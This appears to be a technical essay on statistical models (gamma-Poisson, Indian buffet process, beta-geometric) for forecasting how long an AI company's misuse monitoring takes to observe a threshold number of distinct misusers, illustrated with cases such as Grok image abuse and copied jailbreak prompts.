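AI companies' threat reports sometimes count the accounts in an operation, but how widely the misuse was spread depends on what counts as a user. The counts range from one account to many thousands. Anthropic linked 24,000 accounts, averaging about 670 exchanges each, to distillation by three AI developers. This misuse involved thousands of users if each account counts as one, but only three if each developer does. By contrast, OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes activity by people apparently linked to the Chinese government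 that looked like individuals using ChatGPT rather than large-scale adoption by institutions.

These cases don't show how common either kind is. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, and OpenAI calls its selection "a limited snapshot". Some misusers are also more likely to be found than others. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as ways cases are found, and OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian scam network after a tip from WhatsApp. Such a tip can expose someone who defrauds people over WhatsApp, but probably not someone who asks for one phishing email and never sends it.

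Persistent users are also easier to catch. Suppose each offending conversation has a 2% chance of starting an investigation, and 1,000 people offend once while ten offend 100 times each. Investigators will find about 20 of the 1,000 and nearly nine of the ten, so heavy users are 1% of the misusers but about 30% of the cases found. Choosing only cases with enough evidence to describe raises their share further. For example, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment, and an account with one suspicious question would rarely qualify.

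A company could settle much of this by publishing, for several patterns of misuse, how many users had one sighting, two sightings and so on, along with the period and the share of traffic it monitored. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) comes close, but for signs of distress rather than misuse. It gives the share of users and the share of messages that show these signs. Readers can use the two shares to estimate the average number of such messages per affected user, but not whether a few people sent most of them. There appears to be no published table of this kind for misuse of a private chatbot.

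### When users copy one another

The basic model of sightings assumes that users act independently, so the time of one person's first sighting doesn't help predict another's. It also assumes that each person's rate stays constant. Both assumptions can hold even when users differ greatly. However, users don't act independently if they copy each other, since a single post can bring in many new users at once.

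Suppose a pattern of misuse gains an average of one new user a week from a very large pool, and the threshold is five users. In one case, the users arrive independently. In the other, a post explaining the misuse goes viral at random times, once every ten weeks on average, and ten people immediately try it.

| | Independent users | Viral posts |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
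| Chance of reaching five within one week | 0.4% | 10% |
| Chance of waiting more than 15 weeks | 0.1% | 22% |

If new users arrive ten at a time after viral posts instead of independently, their long-run number is the same, but the average wait doubles and very short and very long waits become far more likely. A forecaster who assumes independence will therefore be much too confident. A pilot will record ten new users at once if it happens to include a viral post, and none otherwise.

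Some users copy misuse prompts. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreak prompts in WildChat were exact copies of texts circulating online. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, looked for insults, threats, jailbreaks and requests for harmful content in 777,453 English conversations from a site where people test and compare models. Of the user messages they flagged, 37% exactly repeated an earlier flagged message. The 6,403 jailbreak flags covered only 2,199 different texts.

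Repeated text doesn't by itself show how many people sent it. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) often found near-identical story prompts coming from different internet addresses in the larger WildChat release. Some of the prompts may have spread through a forum or chat group, but the researchers merged the addresses because they thought it simpler to suppose that one person was using several networks. If a company counting distinct users sees the same prompt from five accounts, the accounts could belong to one person, and the company should merge them. The prompt could also be a trick that is spreading, and then the company should expect more users soon.

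Many X users probably copied one another's requests to Grok in the winter of 2025–26, because the requests were public and others could see both the wording and the result. Requests to undress people in photographs multiplied soon after Grok gained image editing in December, an increase that no forecast based on its use in November could have anticipated. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and estimated that at least 41% of them were sexualised images of women. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites an analysis that found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day.

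For its report *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group, examined requests made during one hour on 7 January. It found that more than half used similar or repeated wording, including dozens of near-identical prompts. This is consistent with users copying each other, but the group found the requests by searching for keywords, which favours repeated wording. It also saw signs of coordinated harassment, so some users may have been acting together rather than copying strangers.

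More elaborate misuse also spreads through software. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to run cyberattacks largely autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, and noted that public tools such as PentAGI now give anyone who downloads them much of the software needed to use it. When someone releases such a tool, many people who were unlikely to misuse a model this way can suddenly do so.

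### When rates change

Each person's rate of misuse may be fairly stable. Hicke and Tomlinson followed Copilot users over six months in 2024 and found that individuals changed their habits very little, while the user population changed about three times as much, mainly because later arrivals used Copilot differently from early ones. They studied the kinds of task people brought and how people wrote, but did not measure misuse. If misuse follows the same pattern, it is reasonable to assume constant personal rates for many users, but the pilot describes only the people who arrived early. Plotting the discovery curve against exposure corrects for growth in traffic only if the new users resemble the old ones.

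Some users change what they request over time. Gupta and colleagues distinguish users who request the same story for months from "story cyclers", who request versions of one story for a while before moving to another. A misuser who behaves like a story cycler might produce thirty sightings in a week and then none. Treating those thirty as a steady weekly rate would greatly exaggerate the user's future activity. It would not affect the current count of distinct users, but it would make users' rates look more uneven than they are over a longer period.

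A new model can attract different people from its first day. In data from Zeng and colleagues, the share of conversations with a harassing or hateful message from the user ranged from 0.5% to 7.2% across models. The models differed most in users' opening messages, before the model had replied, so the variation came mainly from whom each model attracted or what people chose to try on it. Most of the harassing or hateful messages asked for offensive content rather than insulting the model. A company that launches a more capable or more permissive model should therefore be cautious about using personal rates from the previous one.

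Safeguards can change the number of sightings even when users' intentions stay the same. The share of toxic replies in WildChat fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI model update. If a sighting requires the model to comply, an update like this lowers every user's rate at once and lengthens the wait. If refused requests also count, the immediate effect may be small, although people may later give up or reword their requests.

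On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. Fontana and colleagues later found the sexualised images in about 3% of image conversations. This figure is not directly comparable with the much higher earlier ones, because each uses a different definition. The New York Times estimated 41%, and AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of images. Fontana and colleagues say that, without comparable earlier data, they cannot tell whether the restrictions reduced the problem. They found that it continued throughout the five weeks they studied, at a few percent of image conversations on most days and just over 6% on one day.

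A forecaster can plan for some of these changes. Launches, paywalls and new safeguards have known dates, so the company can fit separate rates before and after each one, or forecast only from the latest data. Interruptions are even easier to handle, because they leave no gap in the discovery curve if the forecaster plots it against the number of conversations instead of the date. For example, WildChat's GPT-4 service had no traffic from July to October 2023 because its operators had suspended it for lack of money, so a curve plotted by date would be flat for those months.

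The dates of viral posts aren't known, but their effects can show up in the counts of first sightings. Suppose the number of new users in eight successive weeks is 1, 0, 1, 9, 3, 0, 1 and 1. The mean is 2 and the variance is 8.9. If users acted independently at constant rates, the variance should be no more than about 2, apart from chance and any gradual decline in discoveries. The forecaster should therefore read the conversations from the fourth week. If the nine new users pasted the same text, the forecaster has seen only one event that brought nine people, which gives almost no information about how often such events occur.

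## Calculating the wait with a gamma-Poisson model

The calculation for the two groups of ten users assumed that the forecaster knew every user's rate. In practice, forecasters don't know these rates, especially for users who haven't appeared yet. The *gamma-Poisson model* keeps the Poisson process for each user but assumes that the rates follow a gamma distribution, one of a family of curves for positive numbers. Adjusting one setting can make the rates nearly equal, or make a few high and most close to zero.

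### From personal rates to a discovery curve

Let N be the number of potential misusers and m their average rate in sightings per day. The shape parameter, a, controls how much the rates differ between users. The variance of the rates is m²/a, so when a is small, a few users produce most of the sightings.

A user with rate λ has a chance e^(−λt) of still being unseen at time t. To find this chance for a user picked at random, the forecaster averages it over the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−aλ/m). Multiplying the density by e^(−λt) gives a function of the same form, with a/m + t in place of a/m, so the average is

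[(a/m)/(a/m + t)]^a = (1 + mt/a)^(−a).

The expected number of distinct users seen by time t is therefore

N[1 − (1 + mt/a)^(−a)].

If 1,000 potential misusers average one sighting per person every 100 days, monitoring should record about 1,000 sightings in the first 100 days, whatever the value of a. If all users have the same rate, these sightings come from about 632 people, compared with 500 when a = 1 and 45 when a = 0.01.

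A company rarely knows how many potential misusers there are. For rare misuse that comes mostly from a few people, it can do without that number by using two others: R = Nm, the expected number of sightings per day from everyone together, and the spread parameter θ = Na. The formula then becomes N[1 − (1 + Rt/θ)^(−θ/N)]. If N is very large while R and θ stay the same, this is almost exactly

θ ln(1 + Rt/θ).

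While Rt is much smaller than θ, the curve is close to Rt because nearly every sighting comes from a new user. Once Rt is much larger than θ, each doubling of the time adds about 0.69θ users. After n sightings, the chance that the next one comes from a new user is θ/(θ + n), a formula from mathematical genetics that appears in *Recent progress in coalescent theory* (2009). If θ is 10, the chance is 91% after one sighting, 50% after ten and 9% after a hundred.

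The curve goes back to *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals* (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943). Corbet had collected butterflies in Malaya, and Williams had caught moths in a light trap at Rothamsted, an English research station. Fisher found that the best-fitting value of a for such collections was often too small to distinguish from zero, so he worked out the limit as a approaches zero. In this limit, called the *log-series*, the expected number of species caught exactly n times is θxⁿ/n, where x is slightly below 1 in a large collection. Williams's trap caught 15,609 moths of 240 species in four years, which gives a θ of about 40. The log-series predicts that 40 species would be caught only once, and the actual number was 35.

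Software engineers use the same curve to model failures. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) describes the Musa–Okumoto model, in which the expected number of failures grows with the logarithm of running time, partly because a program runs some of its functions more often than others.

### Fifty users at ten sightings a day

A company sees ten sightings a day of some pattern and is waiting for 50 distinct users. If nobody ever repeats, the expected count reaches 50 after five days. Otherwise, setting the curve equal to k and solving for the time gives

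t = (θ/R)(e^(k/θ) − 1).

| Spread parameter θ | Expected users after one week | Time until the expected count is 50 | Sightings by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 70 | 5 days | 50 |
| 20 | 30 | 22 days | about 220 |
| 10 | 21 | 147 days | about 1,470 |
| 5 | 14 | 30 years | about 110,000 |

The expected volume is ten sightings a day in every row. After a week, the expected counts for θ = 20 and θ = 5 differ only by a factor of about two, but the waits differ by a factor of nearly 500 because θ appears in the exponent.

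In practice, the 30-year figure means that the count will not reach 50 unless something changes, since no company will run the same model for the same users for that long. Williams similarly calculated that catching all 681 British species in the moth families he studied would take nearly half a million years.

Because of the exponent, the wait also depends heavily on the threshold. At θ = 5, lowering k from 50 to 25 cuts the wait from 30 years to 74 days. A company that requires 50 users only because 50 is a round number should therefore check how long it would wait for 25.

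### How widely the wait can vary

These times are based on the expected count, and the actual count varies around it. Zhou, Madrid Padilla and Scott (2014) derived the exact distribution in *Priors for Random Count Matrices* while modelling how often words appear in documents, where each new document may contain words absent from earlier ones. If we treat each day as a document and each user as a word, the number of distinct users seen by time t follows a Poisson distribution with mean θ ln(1 + Rt/θ).

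The distribution of the wait follows from this. Imagine a clock that runs fast at launch and then slows down, so that it always reads θ ln(1 + Rt/θ). New users arrive on this clock at a steady average of one per unit of time, and the reading when the k-th user arrives has a gamma distribution with shape k and rate 1. Dividing by θ shows that

ln(1 + R·T_k/θ) follows a gamma distribution with shape k and rate θ.

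In the main example with θ = 10, this logarithm averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Even that small spread becomes wide when converted back to days, with a 95% range for the wait of about 40 to 650 days. There is about a one-in-ten chance that the fiftieth user takes more than a year to appear. With θ = 20 the range is 11 to 49 days, and with θ = 5 it is 2.3 to 580 years. All these ranges assume that the forecaster knows θ exactly.

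The average wait is longer than the time at which the expected count reaches k, because a few very long waits pull it up. For θ above 1 it is

(θ/R)[(θ/(θ − 1))^k − 1],

which is 193 days at θ = 10, compared with 147 from the curve and a median of 143. At θ = 5 it is 96 years. When θ is 1 or less, the average is infinite, even though under this model the k-th user always appears eventually.

That last feature of the model is unrealistic. The logarithmic curve never levels off, so it can't give a probability that the count never reaches k. The curve is safe to use only when k is a small fraction of everyone who might ever show the pattern. If the company has a rough idea of N, it should use the full formula instead. With θ = 10 and R = 10, the expected count reaches 50 after 168 days if there are 1,000 potential misusers, after 1,023 days if there are 100, and never if there are 40.

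### Estimating θ from a pilot

Now suppose the company doesn't know θ but has a seven-day pilot with 70 sightings from 21 distinct users. Fisher's method is to find the θ at which the curve passes through the data:

21 = θ ln(1 + 70/θ).

Trial and error gives θ ≈ 10.2. When the forecaster estimates R from the same pilot, this is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the pilot's data most probable. For a given total number of sightings, the estimate depends only on the number of distinct users. *Assessing molecular variability in cancer genomes* (2010), which applies the same mathematics to types of cell, notes that this number contains all the sample's information about θ.

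The pilot provides little information. The standard error is about 2.9, and a likelihood-based 95% interval runs from 5.7 to 17.6. A second week at the same rate would reduce the standard error only to about 2.4. Halving the standard error would require a pilot of nearly eleven months, by which time the fiftieth user would probably have appeared anyway.

Fisher's published formula gives a smaller standard error, about 1.9, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the same population were sampled again. A forecaster also has to allow for variation in the population itself, since another set of users with the same θ could have included different heavy users.

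Twenty-one users have already appeared, so the forecast is for the remaining 29. From the formula of Zhou and colleagues, the expected number of new users between day 7 and day t is

θ ln[(θ + 10t)/(θ + 70)].

At the best estimate of θ, the expected number of users reaches 29 about 138 days after launch. At θ = 17.6 it takes 44 days, and at θ = 5.7 it takes 3.4 years. An easy mistake is to put the new values of θ back into the curve from launch, which gives a range of about a month to a decade. At θ = 5.7, that curve gives only 15 users after a week, six fewer than the company has already seen, so the forecast wrongly includes the time needed to find those six.

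Chance variation widens the range further. If θ were exactly 10.2, the fiftieth user would arrive between day 53 and day 428 with 95% probability. Uncertainty in θ stretches that to a rough 95% range of five weeks to five years. A company could conclude from this that it can't count on seeing 50 users this quarter, but the range is too wide to be much help in setting a date.

Errors in the count make the forecast even less reliable. If five of the 21 users were false alarms with one sighting each, the pilot found only 16 genuine users in 65 sightings. The estimate of θ then falls from 10.2 to 6.8, and the forecast wait for 50 genuine users rises from four and a half months to 3.2 years. Checking the 21 accounts for an afternoon is therefore likely to improve the forecast more than collecting another week of data.

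In the invoice case, monitoring had 60 sightings from three users by 20 March, which gives a θ of about 0.66. The average wait for the fifth user is therefore infinite, but with this θ and the same three sightings a day, there is a 12% chance of reaching five users within the next 30 days and a 58% chance within a year. Three users are too few to estimate θ with any confidence, so even the direction of the answer is unclear. The method also fails if every sighting comes from a different user, because the best-fitting θ is then infinite. *Asymptotic Moments Matching to Uniformly Minimum Variance Unbiased Estimation* (2021) proposes an adjustment to the likelihood that avoids such failures.

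### Checking whether the gamma distribution fits

The estimate of θ does not depend on how the 70 sightings are divided among the 21 users, so the forecaster can check the model against that division. Under the log-series with θ = 10.2, about nine users should have one sighting and about four should have two. If instead 18 users have one sighting each and three users account for the other 52, the estimate of θ is the same, but the model is probably wrong.

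The data on sexualised images that X users requested from Grok fail this check. Fitting the curve to 839 users and 1,526 cases gives a θ of about 765. With that value, the model predicts about 510 users with one case and practically nobody with as many as 34. The sample had 669 users with one case, and its nine most active users averaged 34. Matching the variance of the counts instead gives a θ of at most about 200, so two reasonable ways of fitting the same model give estimates that differ by a factor of nearly four.

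The model assumes that each user makes images at a steady rate, so people who made many in one sitting may explain some of the misfit. But the excess of users seen only once could also mean that new users will keep appearing for longer than a logarithmic curve predicts, as they would under a power law.

### What clinical trials have learned from the model

Drug companies have used the same model for years to forecast how quickly hospitals will recruit patients for a trial. Anisimov and Fedorov proposed it for this purpose in 2007. Each hospital, or centre, recruits at random at its own steady rate, and the rates follow a gamma distribution. Mountain and Sherlock (2019), in *Recruitment prediction for multi-centre clinical trials based on a hierarchical Poisson-gamma model*, explain how the forecast uses early results. In the notation used here, a centre that has recruited n patients in t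 days has an estimated rate of

(a + n)/(a/m + t).

This rule also explains why discoveries of new misusers slow down. A user who hasn't appeared after t days has n = 0, so that user's estimated rate falls as t grows. In the main example with θ = 10, a/m is one day, so after a week an unseen user's estimated rate is an eighth of what it was at launch.

However, trial recruitment is easier to forecast. A trial's organisers count every patient, including the tenth from the same hospital, while the company counts each user only once. If repeat sightings counted too, the expected wait for 50 sightings would be five days for any θ. The organisers also have a list of centres, including those that have recruited nobody so far, whereas a company has no list of people who might try a particular kind of misuse.

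Evidence from clinical trials supports the gamma distribution fairly well, but supports constant rates less well. *A systematic review of models to predict recruitment to multicentre clinical trials* reports that Anisimov compared the model with dozens of completed trials run by the drug company GSK and found good agreement when there were more than 20 centres. The review also describes an analysis of nine trials from 1975 to 1982 in which the assumption of equal recruitment rates over three periods did not hold.

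Urbas, Sherlock and Metcalfe (2020), in *Interim recruitment prediction for multi-center clinical trials*, developed a model with declining rates because constant-rate models had given overly optimistic forecasts with ranges that were too narrow. Marketing researchers use the gamma-Poisson model for repeat purchases, but Fader and Hardie (1998), in *Modeling the Evolution of Repeat Buying*, doubt that each person's buying rate is constant for new products, because buying habits are still changing. A newly launched AI model is also a new product, and the pilot covers the period when people are trying it out.

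Ranges can be too narrow even when the rates really are constant. Mountain and Sherlock found that forecasts that treat the estimated settings of the gamma distribution as exact do badly when the forecast period is much longer than the period already observed. In one of their examples, a 400-day trial, their formula implies that a supposed 95% range calculated on day 40 would contain the true number of later recruits only about 71% of the time. They also give a correction that widens the range.

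Their correction is for total recruits and doesn't carry over directly to distinct users, but the mistake it fixes also makes the pilot example's range of 53 to 428 days too narrow. The forecaster in that example uses 7 days of data to predict an event that is likely months away.

### Reading only some conversations

If monitoring covers a random fraction s of conversations, R falls to sR, while θ stays the same because users' rates are still equally uneven. Every wait is therefore 1/s times as long, as it was for the two groups of ten users. With θ = 10, monitoring half of all conversations raises the wait from 147 days to 295, and monitoring a twentieth raises it to eight years. A classifier that misses sightings at random has the same effect, with s equal to its recall.

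The company could instead read every conversation from a random half of its users. This produces the same number of sightings on average, but the company can never see half of the potential misusers. That halves both R and θ, and increases the wait for 50 distinct users from 147 days to 60 years. A company that can read only part of its traffic should therefore sample conversations across all users if it wants to reach a threshold quickly.

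Sampling also weakens the pilot. If the company reads a twentieth of conversations for a week, it can expect three or four sightings instead of 70, which is far too few to estimate θ. It would do better to read as much as it can during the pilot, then reduce the fraction and calculate the wait using the pilot's θ and the new value of sR.

### Growing traffic and new users

When existing users become more active, the forecaster can measure the wait in cumulative exposure instead of days. Anisimov and Oliver (2024) do this for clinical trials in *Patient recruitment forecasting in clinical trials using time-dependent Poisson-gamma model*. They multiply every centre's recruitment rate by the same function of time, then add up that function over the days. For misuse, the function can be the number of conversations per user each day divided by the number on launch day.

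In the main example, with θ = 10, reaching the required count takes as much exposure as 147 days at the launch level of use. If existing users' activity grows by 1% a day, that exposure accumulates in about 91 days. The same growth rate would cut the 30-year wait at θ = 5 to about 16 months, but use would by then have to be more than 100 times its launch level, and growth that large would have to come mainly from new users.

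Adding users shortens the wait much more than increasing each user's activity, because it raises θ as well as R. Doubling everyone's activity from the start cuts the wait at θ = 10 from 147 days to 74. Doubling the number of users instead, with the same spread of rates, cuts it to 11 days, although total traffic is the same.

New users do not usually all arrive on launch day. Trials have the same complication when hospitals open at different times, and Anisimov and Oliver start each centre's clock on the day it opens. A forecaster can do this for groups of users. If group j joins on day u_j and has its own values θ_j and R_j, it contributes

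θ_j ln(1 + R_j(t − u_j)/θ_j)

to the expected count after that day, and the forecaster adds up the groups.

For example, the company might open its model to a second country on day 30, with as many potential misusers as the first and the same spread of rates. By then, the first country has contributed about 34 of the 50 users. The remaining 16 would take until day 147 to appear in the first country alone, but with the second country the expected count reaches 50 on day 33, because its most active misusers appear almost at once. The company should therefore include planned launches in the forecast, even if its estimates of θ for the new country are rough.

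Williams's moths show how leaving out later arrivals can affect a forecast. He divided the catch from 1933 into eight small samples, which averaged 440 moths of about 90 species. These averages give a θ of about 34, and the resulting curve predicts 210 species among the 15,609 moths caught over the full four years. Williams found 240, and attributed the extra species in longer samples to changing conditions. The prediction was only an eighth too low, which is impressive for a sample one thirty-fifth the size. But on the same curve, reaching 240 species would take about 37,900 moths, nearly two and a half times as many as were actually caught.

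## Forecasting without a fixed number of potential misusers

A forecaster using the gamma-Poisson model must either guess N, the number of people who might ever show the pattern, or use the logarithmic curve, which never levels off. Statisticians who forecast visitors to website experiments face the same choice and have tested both kinds of model on real data.

### Guessing the number of users

An A/B test shows randomly chosen visitors different versions of a web page and compares what they do. The test needs a certain number of distinct visitors, so companies want to know early how long it must run. A visitor's first appearance in the test, called a first trigger, corresponds to a first sighting.

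Richardson, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Bayesian Model for Online Activity Sample Sizes*, built a *beta-geometric model* for this purpose at Amazon. Each customer who hasn't yet appeared has a fixed chance of appearing on any given day. These chances vary between customers according to a beta distribution, a family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. If its two settings are a and b, a customer who has not appeared after d days will appear on the next day with probability

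a/(a + b + d).

The expected number of customers first seen that day is this value multiplied by the number not yet seen. The model is essentially the gamma-Poisson model with time measured in whole days instead of continuously, and the parameter a again controls how much customers differ.

When Amazon did not know how many customers had yet to appear, Richardson and colleagues assumed ten times as many as had already appeared. They tuned this multiple on four past experiments. In one example, any multiple from 8 to 30 gave nearly the same forecast for the second week, because doubling the number of unseen customers while halving each one's daily chance of appearing leaves the next week's arrivals almost unchanged.

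The same guess matters a great deal over longer periods. In the invoice case, monitoring had found three users by 20 March. The model assumes ten times as many unseen users, or 30, so its total cannot exceed 33. The forecast could easily reach a threshold of five, but it could never reach 50, whatever pattern the data showed.

The model's forecasts of new customers in Amazon's experiments were off by 33% on average for the second week and 85% for the fourth. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, did worse (44% and 165%) despite training on hundreds of earlier experiments. The beta-geometric forecasts tended to be too low, and Richardson and colleagues suggest this may be because the pool of potential customers was growing. They also set aside models in which one arrival makes others more likely, arguing that customers decide independently. That assumption is reasonable for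 a shopping website, but much less so for a jailbreak prompt that people copy from one another.

### The Indian buffet process

A *Bayesian nonparametric model* avoids the guess by putting no upper limit on the number of users. The best known for this kind of data is the *Indian buffet process*, which Griffiths and Ghahramani introduced in 2006. They imagined diners passing along a buffet with unlimited dishes. Each diner takes some dishes that earlier diners chose, favoring the popular ones, and then tries a few new ones.

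For monitoring, each day corresponds to a diner and each user to a dish. A user seen on n of the first d days is seen on the next day with probability n/(c + d). The number of new users on that next day follows a Poisson distribution with mean γc/(c + d), where γ is the expected number on the first day and c controls how fast the mean falls. If γ is 10 and c is 1, the expected number of new users is 10 on the first day, 5 on the second and 3.3 on the third. The total number of users seen grows logarithmically, much like the curve in the previous section.

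The number of potential misusers is infinite, but the number seen stays finite because nearly all of them have a daily chance of being seen that is extremely close to zero.

Adding a third setting, the *tail exponent* α, makes the total grow faster. In the long run, it follows a power law, growing in proportion to t^α. With α = 0.5, for example, quadrupling the exposure eventually doubles the number of users found. Masoero, Camerlenghi and colleagues (2019) used this version in *More for less* to predict how many new genetic variants a larger study would find.

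*Bayesian analysis of product feature allocation models* (Ghilotti, Camerlenghi and Rigon, 2024) explains that these models belong to one family. If α is negative, the number of potential users is finite and the curve levels off. The curve grows logarithmically if α is zero and as a power law if α is between 0 and 1. A small change in α near zero can therefore determine whether the model limits the number of users.

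The Indian buffet process and its power-law version have a serious weakness for forecasting. Once the settings are fixed, the only feature of the pilot that affects the forecast of new users is its length. Suppose two companies use the same settings and run seven-day pilots. If one finds 10 users and the other finds 40, both get the same forecast for the next week. The logarithmic gamma-Poisson curve has the same weakness once θ and R are fixed.

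In practice, forecasters estimate the settings from the pilot, so the number of users does affect the forecast indirectly. But the model then treats those estimates as exact and gives a Poisson distribution around them, which doesn't allow for the pattern being more or less popular than the settings imply. Camerlenghi, Favaro and colleagues (2021) call this "a questionable oversimplification" in *Scaled process priors for Bayesian nonparametric estimation of the unseen genetic variation*.

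### Using the number of users already seen

To fix this, Camerlenghi and colleagues introduced the *stable beta-scaled process*, again for genetics. Beraha, Masoero and colleagues (2025), in *Online activity prediction via generalized Indian buffet process models*, adapted it to website experiments. It adds an unknown scale, written G here, for the overall popularity of whatever people are doing. The expected number of users whose daily chance of being seen is above s is

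G(s^(−α) − 1).

If G is 10 and α is 0.5, the expected number of users with a daily chance above 1% is 90, and the expected number with a daily chance above 0.01% is 990. The expected number grows without limit as the threshold s approaches zero.

Before the pilot, G follows a gamma distribution with shape c + 1 and rate β (this c is a different setting from the one in the buffet). Let ψ(D) be the expected number of users in D days if G were 1. After a pilot of D₀ days that finds N users, G still follows a gamma distribution, now with shape N + c + 1 and rate β + ψ(D₀). In effect, the forecaster starts as if c + 1 users had already appeared, then adds the N found in the pilot.

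The expected number of new users in the next D₁ days is the average value of G multiplied by the further users expected when G is 1:

(N + c + 1) × [ψ(D₀ + D₁) − ψ(D₀)] / [β + ψ(D₀)].

For example, suppose α is 0.5, c and β are close to zero, and the pilot lasts a week. The model predicts about 21 more users in the second week if the pilot finds 40, and about 41 more if it finds 80.

The full forecast is a *negative binomial distribution*, which is wider than a Poisson distribution with the same mean. If the mean is μ, the variance is μ[1 + μ/(N + c + 1)]. In the example with 40 users, the forecast mean is about 50 more users over the following three weeks, with a standard deviation of 10.6, compared with 7.1 for a Poisson forecast. The extra width matters most when the pilot is small and the forecast is for many more users than were seen in the pilot. Both are typical for rare misuse.

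### Choosing the data and fitting the model

Beraha and colleagues give three versions for different kinds of data. The simplest uses only the day each user was first seen. The second uses whether each user was seen on each day, and the most detailed uses the number of sightings per user per day. With the same settings, the first two give identical forecasts of new users, but their estimates of those settings can differ.

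Beraha and colleagues simulated users who became less active after their first appearance. The first-sighting version forecast much better than the daily version, even when the daily version used the simulation's true settings. The same advantage should hold when bans cut users' activity short.

The forecaster can estimate the settings in two ways. The first, maximum marginal likelihood, is to choose the values that make the pilot data most probable. *Improved Prediction of Future User Activity in Online A/B Testing* (Masoero, Beraha and colleagues, 2024) describes the second, curve fitting, in which the forecaster uses only the first day's data to forecast the rest of the pilot, then chooses the values whose forecast comes closest to what happened. Curve fitting needs only the daily totals of new users, so a company can use it when privacy rules forbid keeping records of individuals. It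 was slightly less accurate than maximum marginal likelihood on data simulated from the statistical model.

Fitting a curve to a seven-day pilot means estimating up to four settings from six running totals. Those totals may well be enough with a million users, because they form a smooth curve, but with 21 users the curve's shape can change noticeably if one person appears on Tuesday instead of Thursday.

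Maximum marginal likelihood can be unstable too, even with plenty of data. On seven pilots of about a million shoppers each, Beraha and colleagues fitted the first-sighting version 50 times from different random starting points. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the median accuracy was around 0.47 in 37 runs and around 0.58 in the other 13. A forecaster should therefore repeat the fit from several starting points and check whether the forecast date changes.

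### Reading the wait from the forecast

Beraha and colleagues write D_M for the number of days after the pilot until the total reaches M distinct users. If M is the threshold k, the waiting time T_k is the length of the pilot plus D_M.

Their quicker method starts with a forecast band. The computer samples many possible values of G and simulates the future discovery curve for each. It keeps, say, the most probable 95% of the curves and records the highest and lowest count among them on every future day. Plotted against time, these counts form a band around the expected curve. The forecaster draws a horizontal line at M, which enters the band at the earliest plausible date and leaves it at the latest.

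The other method simulates the wait directly. The computer draws a value of G, simulates the number of new users day by day, and stops when the total reaches M. Repeating this a thousand times gives a thousand possible waits. The share of simulations that have reached M by a given date estimates the chance of reaching the threshold by then. The results are narrower than those from the band, but the method can be slow with hundreds of thousands of users. Misuse patterns usually involve far fewer users, so direct simulation is the better choice for them.

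### Tests on shopping data

Beraha and colleagues tested the models on three public datasets, using seven-day pilots. The first, published by the University of California, Irvine (UCI), contains purchases from a British online retailer, and its pilots had 34 to 474 customers. The second, REES46, contains visits to an online shop, and its pilots had 957,000 to 1.8 million users. The third comes from 72 experiments by the fashion company ASOS, with 144 arms (an arm is the group that sees one version of the page). ASOS published only the number of first triggers per day.

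The next table gives the median accuracy of the forecast number of new users. An accuracy of 0.84 means an error of 16%, and any error of 100% or more counts as an accuracy of zero.

| Dataset | Tests | First-sighting version | Indian buffet process | Sighting-count version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | 13 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| REES46, separate periods | 7 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| REES46, overlapping periods | 186 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
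| ASOS | 144 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The UCI and REES46 forecasts looked three weeks ahead. The sighting-count version did well on these, and in one UCI test it predicted 508 new customers when the true number was 502. The ASOS forecasts typically looked almost eight weeks ahead. There the ranking changed completely, and the Indian buffet process's score fell from about 0.8 to 0.16. A model that does well over three weeks can evidently be nearly useless over eight, so accurate short forecasts are only weak evidence that a model will predict well further ahead.

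An earlier comparison also favoured the first-sighting version. *A Nonparametric Bayes Approach to Online Activity Prediction* (Beraha, Masoero and colleagues, 2024) compared nine methods on 210 experiments from a large shopping website. The first-sighting version gave the best forecast most often, more than twice as often as the beta-geometric model.

The 2025 tests included forecasts of how long it would take for the total to reach 1.5, 2 or 3 times the number of users in the pilot. This table shows the average error of those forecasts in days. Linear extrapolation assumes that new users keep arriving at the pilot's average rate.

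| Data and target | Arms or periods | Sighting-count version | First-sighting version | Indian buffet process | Linear extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASOS, 1.5 times | 128 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| ASOS, 2 times | 93 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 17.6 |
| ASOS, 3 times | 38 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 18.7 | 22.8 |
| REES46, 1.5 times | 107 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| REES46, 2 times | 107 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
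| REES46, 3 times | 107 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

The sighting-count version did best or tied for best every time, but on REES46 a straight line did almost as well. The 107 periods are also far from independent, because each lasts 107 days and starts one day after the previous one starts.

In one ASOS arm with 448,882 users in the seven-day pilot, linear extrapolation predicted that the total would double by day 14, and the sighting-count version predicted day 28. The total actually doubled on day 31, so an experimenter who relied on linear extrapolation would have stopped 17 days too early. Linear extrapolation from a seven-day pilot predicts doubling on day 14 whatever the data, so it is an easy method to beat. The sighting-count version's error of only three days is better evidence of its accuracy.

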